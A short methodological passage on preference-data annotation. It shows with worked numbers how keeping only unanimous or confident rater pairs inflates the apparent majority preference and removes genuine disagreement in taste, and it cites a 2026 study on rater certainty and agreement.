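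Filtering for agreement also makes the majority preference look more common than it is. Suppose that 60% of people firmly prefer dry explanations, 40% firmly prefer warm ones, and three people chosen at random judge each pair. All three choose the dry explanation 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and the warm one 6.4% of the time (0.4³). A researcher who keeps only unanimous pairs keeps 28% of them, and the dry explanation wins in 77% of those. With panels of five, it would win in 88%. Everyone in this example would repeat their choices perfectly, so the filter removes no noise.

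A confidence filter is less likely to remove personal taste, because someone can be sure of an unusual preference, and it can still raise agreement. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people judged 150 pairs and said how certain they felt. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. AI judges then filtered the pairs and mostly removed those people disagreed on rather than those they found difficult. A filter may therefore remove cases where people are fairly confident but still disagree.

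A researcher studying taste should keep the pairs that raters disagree on, record who chose what, and show the pairs to the same people again to separate personal taste from noise.
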